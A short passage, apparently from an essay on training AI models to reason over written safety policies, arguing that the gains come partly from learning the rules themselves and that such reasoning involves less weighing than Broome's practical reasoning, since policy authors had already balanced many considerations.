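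The training taught the models the rules as well as the habit of reasoning about them, so the written steps can't account for all of the improvement. Working out which policy covers a request and how to respond is close to what Broome means by practical reasoning. But it requires less weighing than the method's name suggests, because the people who wrote the policies had already decided how to balance many of the competing considerations.
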